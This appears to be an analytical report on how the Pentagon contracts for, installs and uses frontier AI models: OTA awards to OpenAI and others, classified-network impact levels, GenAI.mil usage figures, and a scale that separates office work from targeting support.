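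The clause is weaker evidence of targeting. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, so a targeting model would need looser limits. But a model that summarizes intelligence reports about bombings or writes code to test a network's defenses might need them too.

### The buyer

The CDAO buys for the whole department, so its purchases are hard to interpret. An analyst can learn more from a buyer with one mission, such as US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. OpenAI signed an agreement with Cyber Command in October 2025, and HigherGov's *HB00012690001* is the database entry for it.

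| | CDAO award | Cyber Command award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Prototype OTA | Prototype OTA |
| Start | June 16, 2025 | October 16, 2025 |
| End | June 15, 2027, after an extension | October 15, 2026 |
| Headline value | $200 million | None |
| Obligated | $2.0 million (record of March 2026) | $3.5 million (record of October 2025) |
| Stated purpose | Prototypes for warfighting and enterprise use | "AI platform training" |

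The lesser-known contract committed about 75% more money. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found only one earlier human-written discussion of it, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm. The contract was too small to appear in the Pentagon's daily notices, which cover only contracts of $7.5 million or more, and this helps explain the lack of attention.

Cyber Command attacked Iranian communications early in the war that began on February 28, 2026, while the agreement was in force. The agreement barely changes the odds that OpenAI's tools were used against Iran. "AI platform training" most naturally means teaching staff to use a product, and the record's product code, U012, belongs to the federal category for education and training. The agreement does make it more likely that people who conduct cyber operations use OpenAI's tools for something.

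Poulson also points out that the agreement was active on March 2, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. The agreement did not contradict the announcement because Cyber Command is a combatant command rather than an intelligence agency, though one officer has led both it and the NSA. The announcement therefore did not mean that OpenAI had no customer in that part of the Pentagon.

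### From prototype to production

A successful prototype can lead to a much larger contract that no other company can bid for. 10 U.S.C. 4022 allows this if the government chose the prototype's maker competitively and the maker completed the project successfully. The defense procurement rule *206.001-70 Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* also requires the original solicitation and agreement to have provided for follow-on production. HigherGov's records list all four CDAO awards as competed, so the awards appear to meet the first condition. The public notices do not mention a follow-on provision.

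The page with OpenAI's notice also has an example of what can follow a prototype award. The Military Sealift Command hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, without competition, to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The contract's notice cites the exception for prototype projects. The contract is capped at $96 million, and the Navy committed $30 million of that from a working capital fund, which pays for continuing services. OpenAI's award has the same kind of origin but none of these later features.

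The move to production may be hard to see. Congress changed the U.S. Code to make clear that a follow-on award can be part of the prototype agreement, so production can start with an amendment to that agreement instead of a new contract. Companies may also move the work to an ordinary contract, as the makers of ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined planned to do. The Pentagon doesn't systematically track those contracts and doesn't know how many of its prototypes have led directly to production.

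An analyst therefore has to look for other evidence that a prototype has become a regular product.

| Sign of production | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement or operating funds | The Pentagon is buying a finished product or service | Research funds sometimes pay for things in daily use |
| Its own budget line | Planners expect to pay for it again | A model can sit inside a larger program's line |
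| Program of record (an approved program with continuing funding) | A military service has committed to it | The program may be a broader system that could change models |
| Number of regular users | Staff depend on it | Officials often give the number who have access |
| Renewal | The buyer still wants it | An extension can be nearly free |

The last two rows describe real cases. Vincent reported that the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil portal to reach more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, but that figure is the number of people eligible to log in, not the number who use it. OpenAI's one-year extension raised the award's recorded value by one dollar.

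On the public evidence, none of the four awards had formally become a production contract by early October 2026. OpenAI's was still a prototype in the March record, and the Pentagon had canceled Anthropic's. The evidence on Google and xAI is thinner. Records of their awards from August 2025 show prototypes, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google gained access to classified work through an amendment to its existing $200 million contract rather than a new production award.

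In practice the military had already moved beyond experiments. eWeek reported that Google's prototype contract also covered using Gemini on GenAI.mil. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that relying solely on one model had been a mistake and that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic. The department wouldn't have needed months to replace a model it was only trying out. Some of that reliance came through Palantir's products rather than Anthropic's own contract, but it still shows that the word "prototype" on a developer's contract is poor evidence that the military isn't using its model for real work.

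The agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 don't settle the matter either. The department did not disclose what it would pay. An official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the eight companies had active contracts and others had agreements with formal contracts to follow (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). OpenAI said its part of the announcement referred to the deal it had made earlier in the year, so counting both would count one agreement twice.

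### Finding the records

These awards probably don't appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public website on federal spending. OTAs fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules, and Poulson explains that this exempts them from disclosure there.

The main public source for OTAs was a different database, the Federal Procurement Data System. In late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where the login requirement applies. SAM.gov also limits how much data software can download. The old system's data feed still worked when Poulson wrote about the change that spring, so reports that the whole system had shut down were wrong. But casual readers could no longer check an award with a simple search, and journalists compiling thousands of records were left with a slower and less certain method.

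A record can also be false. Poulson describes two $1 subawards to OpenAI that a security researcher inserted into official databases to demonstrate a flaw. The researcher said he could have entered any amount. Years earlier, Poulson had found a supposed $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, whose description named a homeless shelter. An unexpected subaward needs confirmation from the buyer or the company before it counts as evidence.

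Agreement numbers are more reliable search terms than company names. Searching for HQ0883-25-9-0015 brings up the award for AIQ Phase, and searching for the same number without hyphens brings up its database entry. Amendments have the same number, so a later increase in funding should be easier to trace.

### Whether small sums mean small uses

The 2025 awards can be read as trials. The Pentagon spread about $8 million of research money over four suppliers, set a provisional date a year away and kept the option to spend more, as a cautious buyer would if it didn't yet know what the models were good for.

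Critics reply that inexpensive software can still matter. Developers have already paid to train their models for the commercial market, so the Pentagon doesn't have to fund their development as it would for a new missile. It may also pay to use a model through a cloud provider or another contractor. In announcing the awards, the CDAO noted that the department already offered AI models through an Army workspace and Maven. Even office use can have serious effects. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that small errors in administrative work could build up and affect intelligence or military decisions.

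The record of OpenAI's contract supports the critics on this point. In February 2026 an amendment extended the agreement to classified networks, a large change in what the military could do with the model, but the database entry from the end of March shows almost no change in the contract's value. The money for classified use may have come later or through another channel, but either way the visible sum was a poor guide to the scope of the work.

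A small payment is almost no evidence against targeting, but it is better evidence against the claim that military priorities direct a developer's research (level 4). Fortune reported that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026. The $2 million the Pentagon committed at signing is about 0.01% of that, and even the full $200 million would be about 1%. A company might still change its research plans in the hope of winning larger contracts later, but it would have little reason to do so for the money already committed.

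The same figures suggest that the Pentagon had little financial control over these developers. It could cancel Anthropic's contract without seriously damaging the company. To put real pressure on a developer that large, the government had to threaten its business with other customers.

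## Access to classified networks

Pentagon staff handle secret documents on networks kept separate from the public internet, so a model has to be installed on those networks before anyone can use it on secret material. Installation takes time and involves several offices, which makes it better evidence of military interest than a contract alone. But news reports often describe a model as already running when only an agreement has been signed.

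### How a model reaches a secret network

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves cloud services for the Pentagon, sets out the rules for work up to the Secret level in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

The model first needs a place to run, and DISA requires a Secret-level cloud to have its own infrastructure, separate from the provider's other systems. This rules out an ordinary commercial data center, but the separate cloud can otherwise be a close copy of the commercial one.

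Part of the Pentagon then has to sponsor the service for a security assessment. If DISA accepts the results, it grants a provisional authorization, which covers only that service and not the company that sells it.

Even after a service has a provisional authorization, an office that wants to use it needs an authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the risk of using the service with that office's information. If the official belongs to one component of the department, such as the Army, only that component may use the service. A claim that the Pentagon has authorized a model can therefore refer to just one component.

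Technicians next connect the service to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network. DISA's companion manual for military customers, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), requires the connection to run through a controlled gateway. Administrators then set up accounts for cleared staff. From then on, someone has to bring in each new version of the model, since the network cannot simply download it.

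### Impact levels and the meaning of "IL7"

An impact level combines the sensitivity of the data with the harm that would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. DISA's manual defines four levels.

| Level | Data it covers |
| --- | --- |
| IL2 | Public information and some internal information of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information and other mission data |
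| IL5 | Unclassified information that needs more protection, including data from national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The numbers have gaps because an earlier scheme had six levels, as a DISA presentation, *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, records.

None of these schemes has a seventh level. DISA's manual excludes all work above Secret and directs readers to other Pentagon policies and to the intelligence agencies' own approved clouds. A newer edition from December 2025 still has four levels, according to the cloud vendor Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026). Yet the War Department's May 1, 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, refers to "Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments" without defining the term.

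Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Oracle, one of the eight companies, doesn't use the term when it describes its own government clouds. It lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and then "Top Secret and Special Access Programs", according to Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026). Special access programs limit information to named people, even among those with clearances.

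IL7 is therefore best read as shorthand for everything above Secret. Outsiders can look up the requirements for IL6, but there is no public equivalent for IL7. A company that claims to be "at IL7" might have its model on one Top Secret network or on several.

### Agreement, authorization, installation and use

Headlines tend to treat four events as one. An agreement sets the terms between the company and the Pentagon. An authorization means officials accept the risk of running a particular service on a particular network. The model is installed when it is running there and people can log in, and it is in regular use when staff depend on it for their work.

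These events can be months apart. When the Pentagon launched its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join it. Vincent reports that both arrived on August 31, 2026, almost nine months later. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes part of the ChatGPT delay to months of security testing, even at IL5, where the data is unclassified.

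An agreement to deploy AI on classified networks is easily confused with approval to do so, as Breaking Defense's headline shows. The outlet wrote that the Pentagon had "cleared" the eight companies and that their AI was now approved for IL6 and IL7. But the Pentagon's release mentions only agreements, under which the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products, and some of those agreements were still unfinished.

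### What the record documents

Claude's access to classified networks is the best documented. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through a Palantir system accredited at IL6 and hosted on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer with a model on classified networks. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, because a cloud provider could have installed another company's model earlier without announcing it.

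The best evidence that the military relied on Claude came from the effort to remove it. In May 2026, Breaking Defense described Claude as already in use on classified networks through Maven. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved to other models "months ago". Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, which is credible because it embarrasses his department.

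OpenAI's agreement of February 27, 2026 is also well documented, because the company published some of the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). But OpenAI had only an agreement at that point. Its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Michael's September remark that troops on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude is evidence that ChatGPT had been installed, but weaker evidence that troops used it regularly, since people can form a preference during a trial.

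At least three of the eight companies in the May announcement already had deals for classified work, so the announcement added fewer than eight new suppliers. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had reached its deal in February, and Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* notes that news of Google's came out the same week as the announcement.

Reflection is the clearest case of an agreement that came before a public model. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in July that the startup had yet to release one. It might have had a private model to install, but the agreement doesn't show that it did.

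| Model or company | Agreement | Authorization | Installation | Regular use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Yes, through Palantir | Yes, for Palantir's IL6 system | Yes | Yes, until the Pentagon moved its work elsewhere |
| ChatGPT | Yes, February 2026 | Not published | Yes, from an official's remark | Suggested by the same remark |
| Grok | Yes, February 2026 | Not published | Yes, from an official's remark | Suggested by the same remark |
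| Gemini | Yes, April 2026 | Not published | Not documented | Not documented |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Announced in May 2026, some still unfinished | Oracle reports authorized clouds, which is not the same as an authorized model | Not documented | Not documented |

The table covers classified networks only. Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, but that is no evidence that it runs at IL6.

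### What access shows

An authorization at IL6 shows that at least one office wanted the model enough to sponsor it and that an official formally accepted the risk. Someone also paid for separate infrastructure, though the Pentagon may not have covered the whole cost. The May release commits the companies to providing resources, and a company hoping for larger contracts might pay for an installation that few people in the military had asked for.

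A developer's access to classified networks doesn't show what its AI is used for there. These networks carry budgets, travel plans and personnel matters as well as intelligence. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Such work could involve highly secret documents and still be clerical. Conversely, DISA allows mission data "used in direct support of military or contingency operations" at IL4, a level for unclassified data. Because the level rates the data, it is only a rough guide to how close the work is to the use of force.

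Access to a classified network also isn't evidence that a model's answers are good. DISA's assessors check whether a service protects data and stays available, but not whether a model summarizes an intelligence report correctly.

Access is close to a requirement for targeting, so its absence is more informative than its presence. Suppose that 95% of the models that support targeting have access to a secret network, along with half of the other models the Pentagon uses. Confirmed access would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and would raise a 20% prior probability that a model supports targeting to about 32%. Confirmed lack of access would have a ratio of 0.1 and would lower it to about 2%. Lack of access is hard to confirm, however, because a developer missing from the Pentagon's announcements may still have a model on the network.

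### Old models on isolated networks

A model on an isolated network stays the same until someone replaces it. A new version has to pass through the controls between the networks, and a large enough change may need a new security review. The developer keeps releasing models to the public in the meantime. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". If approval takes as long as it did for GenAI.mil, the version staff receive could be well behind the public one.

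Test results for a developer's newest model are poor evidence of what the military can do with that developer's AI, because classified networks may run an older version. An analyst needs the version number and installation date, which the Pentagon rarely publishes for classified systems. Frequent updates would also be a useful sign, because they would mean the Pentagon had a routine for installing new models and was willing to keep paying for it.

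The installed version can also differ from every public one, because a developer could adapt a model for classified work without releasing it elsewhere. The model's age would then be a poor guide to how well it does that work.

### Who can watch or change the model

OpenAI claims more control after installation than developers usually have. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field or on a weapon. The company runs and can update its own classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military users. OpenAI argues this setup lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon is keeping to the agreed limits.

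The setup gives OpenAI more information than a written promise would. But a classifier works mostly from text, and a request to summarize recent activity around a building could look the same whether an officer is planning an evacuation or a strike. If OpenAI's engineers noticed a violation, secrecy rules could stop them from telling the public. OpenAI could end the contract, but then it could no longer see what the military was doing.

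OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, since that would require running the models at the edge. This argument works for a drone that has to operate without a connection, but it is less convincing for a weapon linked to a data center, or for a system in which a cloud model picks targets and passes them to simpler software on the weapon.

OpenAI's agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asks how this exclusion would apply to a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task on its behalf. Blocking the agency's accounts would not prevent that, so OpenAI would need some way to tell whom each piece of work was for.

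Control also depends on whether the Pentagon buys a finished application or rents only computing power. Under DISA's division of duties, the provider of a finished application secures and runs the software, while the customer sets the policy for using it. A customer that rents only computing power is responsible for the operating system and the applications. If the military installs a model's weights on rented machines, the developer may not be able to see or change anything.

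The approval process gives the state some influence in return. DISA can revoke an authorization, and it reviews any change in a cloud provider's ownership, with six months' notice. These powers count as conditions on the scale of state control, but they apply to any cloud company that wants the business, including those that only store files.

### Routes that bypass the developer

A model can reach a classified network without its developer signing an agreement with the Pentagon. The developer may license it to a cloud provider or an integrator, which then sells it to the military as part of a larger product. DISA lets assessors examine an unapproved service as part of the product that contains it, without giving the service its own authorization. DISA's catalog of approved services could therefore list the product but not the model inside it.

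Open-weight models are even easier to put on a classified network, since a contractor can download one and transfer it. Michael told CNBC in May that the new agreements included open-source providers, which he called a new effort for the department.

A model may be in use even if its developer has been excluded. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. The May list, which leaves out the developer whose model the military had used most, is therefore not a reliable record of the models on classified networks.

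### Senator Warren's questions

On July 6, 2026, two months after the announcement, Warren (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ten questions and asked for answers by July 20, unclassified where possible. She requested the full terms with all eight companies and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February and whether the Pentagon had refused Anthropic any language that it offered to another company. Other questions covered Reflection's selection, autonomous weapons and the analysis of bulk data about Americans.

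Her most useful question for judging military use is whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection and, if so, which tools it uses and how. A specific answer would identify the task the AI performs, which access to a classified network alone does not reveal. She also asked how the department chooses a model for a given use and how it tests competing models for accuracy. The answers would help show whether anyone had checked the output's quality.

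It is unclear whether the Pentagon replied. Silence would be weak evidence that it uses AI for targeting, because a department that used AI only for paperwork might also refuse to hand over contracts during a lawsuit with one of its suppliers.

Michael had said that the agreements would help the military "achieve absolute decision superiority", and Warren took this to suggest that the Pentagon meant to use the models in tasks such as selecting targets. That is possible, but officials use such phrases about almost any technology. She made a stronger objection that the May release cited only how much staff had used AI as proof of success. The release also claimed that GenAI.mil had cut many tasks from months to days, but it gave no examples. The portal is unclassified, so neither the usage nor the claimed time savings concern classified work.

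She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use" terms. If the report is right, the Pentagon had a reason to announce the agreements early and to make the list long, whatever stage each installation had reached. The announcement would then be partly evidence of state pressure on a developer.

### A Chinese reading

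In *Drawing the Line*, a June 2026 essay from Fudan University in China, Zhang Aoran reads the same announcement as a sign that the US military is moving from separate AI experiments to permanent deployment. He thinks the important change is that models, cloud computing and operational data are coming together on classified networks, in a system the military can keep upgrading.

The Pentagon says it uses several suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Zhang's most original argument is that this also weakens each company's ability to enforce its own rules, because the military can turn to another supplier. The government's contract terms and network access rules then become the limits that matter. Anthropic's removal fits this reading, although the Pentagon had acted against the company before it announced the May agreements.

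Zhang declines to blame AI for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because the public evidence doesn't show that a model or Maven caused it. He also describes a "visibility gap" on classified networks, where outsiders have to piece together what happens from official statements, anonymous remarks and fragments of hearings.

He is less careful about the agreements themselves. He repeats the claim that the Pentagon had authorized all eight companies for IL6 and IL7, citing Breaking Defense. His account of deployment relies largely on American press releases and news reports, so it adds an interpretation but little independent evidence. An American analyst who cited the essay as confirmation from China would be counting the Pentagon's own announcement twice.

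## Telling office use from combat use

The network that a model runs on gives only a rough idea of what the military does with it. News reports usually add the name of a task, such as "intelligence analysis", but often leave out where the result goes. Five questions help to place a reported use on the scale of military use:

1. Who or what receives the model's output?
2. What decision does the output feed into?
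3. How many people could still stop or change the outcome before anyone uses force?
4. How much time do they have to check the output?
5. What would happen if the output were wrong?

The level depends on who receives the model's output and what decision it informs. If the output informs a decision that any large organization makes, such as whom to promote, the use is office work (level 0). If it helps staff understand an enemy or plan an operation, the use is support (level 1). If it helps them choose a particular target, or decide when and how to attack it, the model is part of a targeting system (level 2). Levels 3 and 4 need separate evidence.

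The answers about people, time and errors don't change the level, but they show how effective the human check is. A person counts as a check only if they can say no and can see evidence besides the model's output. If two officers approve a strike after reading the same AI summary, the second approval adds little protection against a mistake in that summary.

Human review of a model's output can be meaningless when there is too little time for it. If a model lists 80 possible targets and an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare each one with the original images, four analysts could check only 24 in two hours. The other 56 would go forward unchecked, even if an officer signed the whole list.

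News reports often answer only one or two of these questions. In that case, recording a range, such as "level 1 or 2", is better than guessing.

### Four tasks

The answers below are typical ones, and a real system may differ.

| Task | Recipient | Decision | People before force | Time to check | Result of an error | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting a personnel report | A supervisor | A promotion or posting | Too many to trace | Days | An unfair rating, open to appeal | 0 |
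| Summarizing intercepted messages | An intelligence analyst | Anything from a weekly briefing to a strike | Several, or one or two in a hurry | Minutes to days | A missed warning or a wrong suspect | 1, or 2 if it feeds target selection |
| Ranking possible targets | A targeting officer | What to strike first | One or two | Minutes to hours | A strike on the wrong place | 2 |
| Directing an armed drone | The drone | Where it flies and what it attacks | One or none after launch | Seconds | A strike on the wrong place, with little chance to stop it | 2 |

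The personnel report is office work even if someone writes it on a warship, but rules still apply. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) notes that Navy guidance bars personally identifiable information from the Pentagon's chatbot portal, so a supervisor would have to leave out the sailor's name and other identifying details.

The drone is also easy to classify, because a machine acts directly on the output. The classification depends mainly on whether the drone is armed or finds targets for something that is. A drone that inspects a runway for cracks, for example, is used for maintenance rather than combat.

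Summaries of intercepted messages are harder to classify. One side can argue that the model only reads, and that an analyst and a commander still decide. The other side can reply that the analyst sees only what the summary includes. If the model leaves out a message about a family moving into a building, nobody who relies on the summary will know it is missing. The dispute is about whether the analyst checks the original messages, and whether the summaries go to people who write briefings or people who pick targets.

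People disagree about how to classify target ranking for a similar reason. Suppose officers choose 80 sites, a model ranks them, and an officer approves each strike. If the force can strike only ten sites that day, the ranking largely determines which ten, and officers may never look at the rest. That is enough to put the model at level 2, although a defender of the system would say that humans chose every target.

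### What "decision support" leaves open

"Decision support" fits both the summary and the ranking, because it means only that a person makes the final decision. It doesn't specify how much is left for that person to decide. The War Department used similarly broad wording in May 2026, when it wrote that AI on classified networks would "augment warfighter decision-making", a phrase that covers both a weather report and a ranked list of buildings to bomb.

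The label can also affect what a contract allows. If an officer approves a model's ranking, even after only a brief look, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI's ban on "high-stakes automated decisions" doesn't apply.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a good example of the problem in June. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said that people still develop target lists "independent of AI", but that AI could suggest when to strike a target someone else had selected, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. He presented this as a way to make better and faster decisions. This use belongs at level 2 on the scale, because the timing of a strike is part of engaging the target and may change who is killed.

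Michael described what AI could do, which is weaker evidence than a description of what it does. His claim about target lists is also hard to reconcile with the press report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran.

Evidence about how officers treat the output would be more useful than the label. The rate at which they reject a model's suggestions helps somewhat, but a rate near zero could mean that the model is very good or that nobody is checking. Testers could tell the difference by slipping known errors into the output and counting how many the officers catch.

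### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025 with a government version of Gemini. In an email quoted on Joint Base San Antonio's website, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the portal was already on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31, 2026, although Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) had described Grok as already there in February. Vincent reports that the Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

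Most of the uses officials describe are office work, such as travel forms, job descriptions, market research for purchases and reports to Congress. Michael said in June that at this level he was talking about "the average employee" and not warfighters in Central Command. Pentagon and OpenAI officials also told Tucker they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. That is only a statement of intent, but the portal's restriction to unclassified work makes it more believable.

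GenAI.mil's technical limits would be better evidence. In September, one unnamed official told Vincent that the portal had no API access, meaning other software could not send requests to its models. If so, engineers could not connect the portal to a weapon or targeting system, and staff would have to copy text in and out by hand.

The same official complained that they could not build agents, which conflicts with the Pentagon's figures. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, says that staff had built 100,000 agents within about two weeks in April. A Pentagon team was also teaching sailors to build them in July. The official's user account may lack a feature that others have. Or the Pentagon may be counting saved instructions for a repeated task as agents, while the official may have wanted a program that acts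 on its own across several systems. The claim about API access comes from the same person, so it needs confirmation too.

At least one reported use goes beyond office work. According to Military Times, the Pentagon told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise covering US Southern Command's region. This is military planning, so it belongs at level 1, even though the order was for an exercise. Unclassified work can rise above level 0, so the portal should not get a single rating.

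### What the user counts measure

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the latest figure and attributes it to the Pentagon's top AI officer. One of the earlier figures comes from the CDAO (2026), which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | Breaking Defense |
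| April | 1.2 million | Unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | People who have used it | War Department |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop, quoting Michael |
| June 26 | 1.6 million | People who have used it | CDAO |
| August 31 | 1.7 million | Unique users since launch | Military Times |
| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

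Most of these figures include everyone who has ever used the portal. Michael's "every day" figure almost certainly does too, though The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated it as 1.5 million daily users. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per person in five months, or two a week. At one prompt each per day, 1.5 million people would have sent 57 million in 38 days.

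The September figure would mean that at least 300,000 people tried the portal for the first time in just over three weeks. That is possible, since ChatGPT and Grok had just become available, but the Pentagon should clarify whether the figure counts only one week's users.

The December figure of 80,000 AI users, which Michael compared with his 1.5 million, is also doubtful. An earlier Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, had 700,000 users before it closed that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Some of the growth was probably people moving from one chatbot to another, not always by choice. Military Times reports that the Navy ordered its organizations to switch to GenAI.mil by April 30.

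Companies can add to the confusion. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", nearly three times the actual number of users.

Even an accurate count of users would be a poor measure of combat power. A targeting team of twenty would add as many users as twenty clerks writing award citations. A large count is about equally likely whether or not the military uses frontier models for targeting.

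### Whether office work adds to military strength

Some people argue that widespread office use matters more than this suggests, because wars also depend on trained staff, good data, quick planning and supplies. Michael made part of this argument in June, when he said AI could help with much of the work that leads up to combat power, such as the physics and simulation behind a new weapon.

The evidence on training is mixed. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for courses, only about 3% of the portal's users. But some of the skills seem to carry over to work closer to combat. The GenAI.mil Task Force is a Pentagon team that works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). It also builds tools on Maven, which commanders use partly for targeting. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick,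 described this work in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An officer who learns to automate supply reports could use much of the same knowledge in a targeting team.

The Pentagon is also connecting more data to the portal. In June the CDAO began moving its policy search tool there, starting with a link to Gemini. Policy documents are fairly harmless, but Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a more sensitive hypothetical case to MeriTalk. An AI system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment records could work out which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, even though no single record contains the answer. If a commander used that answer to plan an operation, the same model and records would move from level 0 to level 1.

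Logistics may offer the largest gains. The Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer said that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency wants to use predictions to order them earlier. Earlier ordering could matter a great deal in a long war, but the forecasts may not require a frontier model.

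The argument is plausible, but it concerns how useful the work is to a military, which the scale doesn't measure. Payroll and truck repair also help armies win wars, but they are far removed from the use of force.

The size of the benefit is also unclear. Michael said AI could cut a report to Congress from 200 hours of staff time to five. Hetrick said an agent built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The Pentagon reported that nine writers took six weeks to do work for the XVIII Airborne Corps that would traditionally have taken a much larger staff six to nine months. All these figures come from people promoting the technology. No independent measurement of GenAI.mil's military effect, or of the time it saves, appears to be public.

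The corps's result is the most impressive, since planning speed matters in war. But a team assigned to one urgent job may work faster than usual with any tool, and producing an order faster is an improvement only if the order is about as good. Hetrick's team uses several platforms, so his figure may not be evidence about GenAI.mil. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, writes that it is not yet clear how good the Pentagon's AI-assisted work is. She also cites analysts who found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day in the wider economy but raised productivity little or not at all.

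Glassman told DefenseScoop not to expect "cold, hard metrics" for every gain, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. He is probably right about the department as a whole, but single tasks are much easier to test. The Army could give two similar staffs the same planning problem, let only one use the portal, and have officers grade the orders without knowing which staff wrote them. Any comparison of time would have to include the time spent fixing the model's mistakes.

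## Defense contractors that build models into targeting systems

Unlike a chatbot on GenAI.mil, a targeting system needs live video, a map of friendly forces and a way to pass an order to a pilot. Frontier developers don't normally supply these, but integrators, the contractors that build other companies' models into military systems, often already have them. A frontier model therefore usually reaches a weapon through an integrator.

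The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024. Many military sensors produce data in their own formats, and a developer working alone would have to make the data compatible and then get the result approved for secret networks. Anthropic avoided most of that work in November 2024 by putting Claude inside a Palantir system that already had approval. The drawback was that Palantir now stood between Anthropic and the people using its model.

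News reports use "Maven" for several things. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage. Part of it moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and became a program of record there in 2023. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, and the Pentagon ordered the same status for it in 2026.

### From sensor data to a strike

Most of the steps in Maven's targeting process don't need a language model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the process in March 2026, and CSIS and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describe it. Computer-vision software finds a possible target in drone or satellite footage and draws a yellow box around it. A user selects the detection and moves it into a workflow for action with a few clicks. Another program ranks the aircraft or other weapons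 that could attack the target. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

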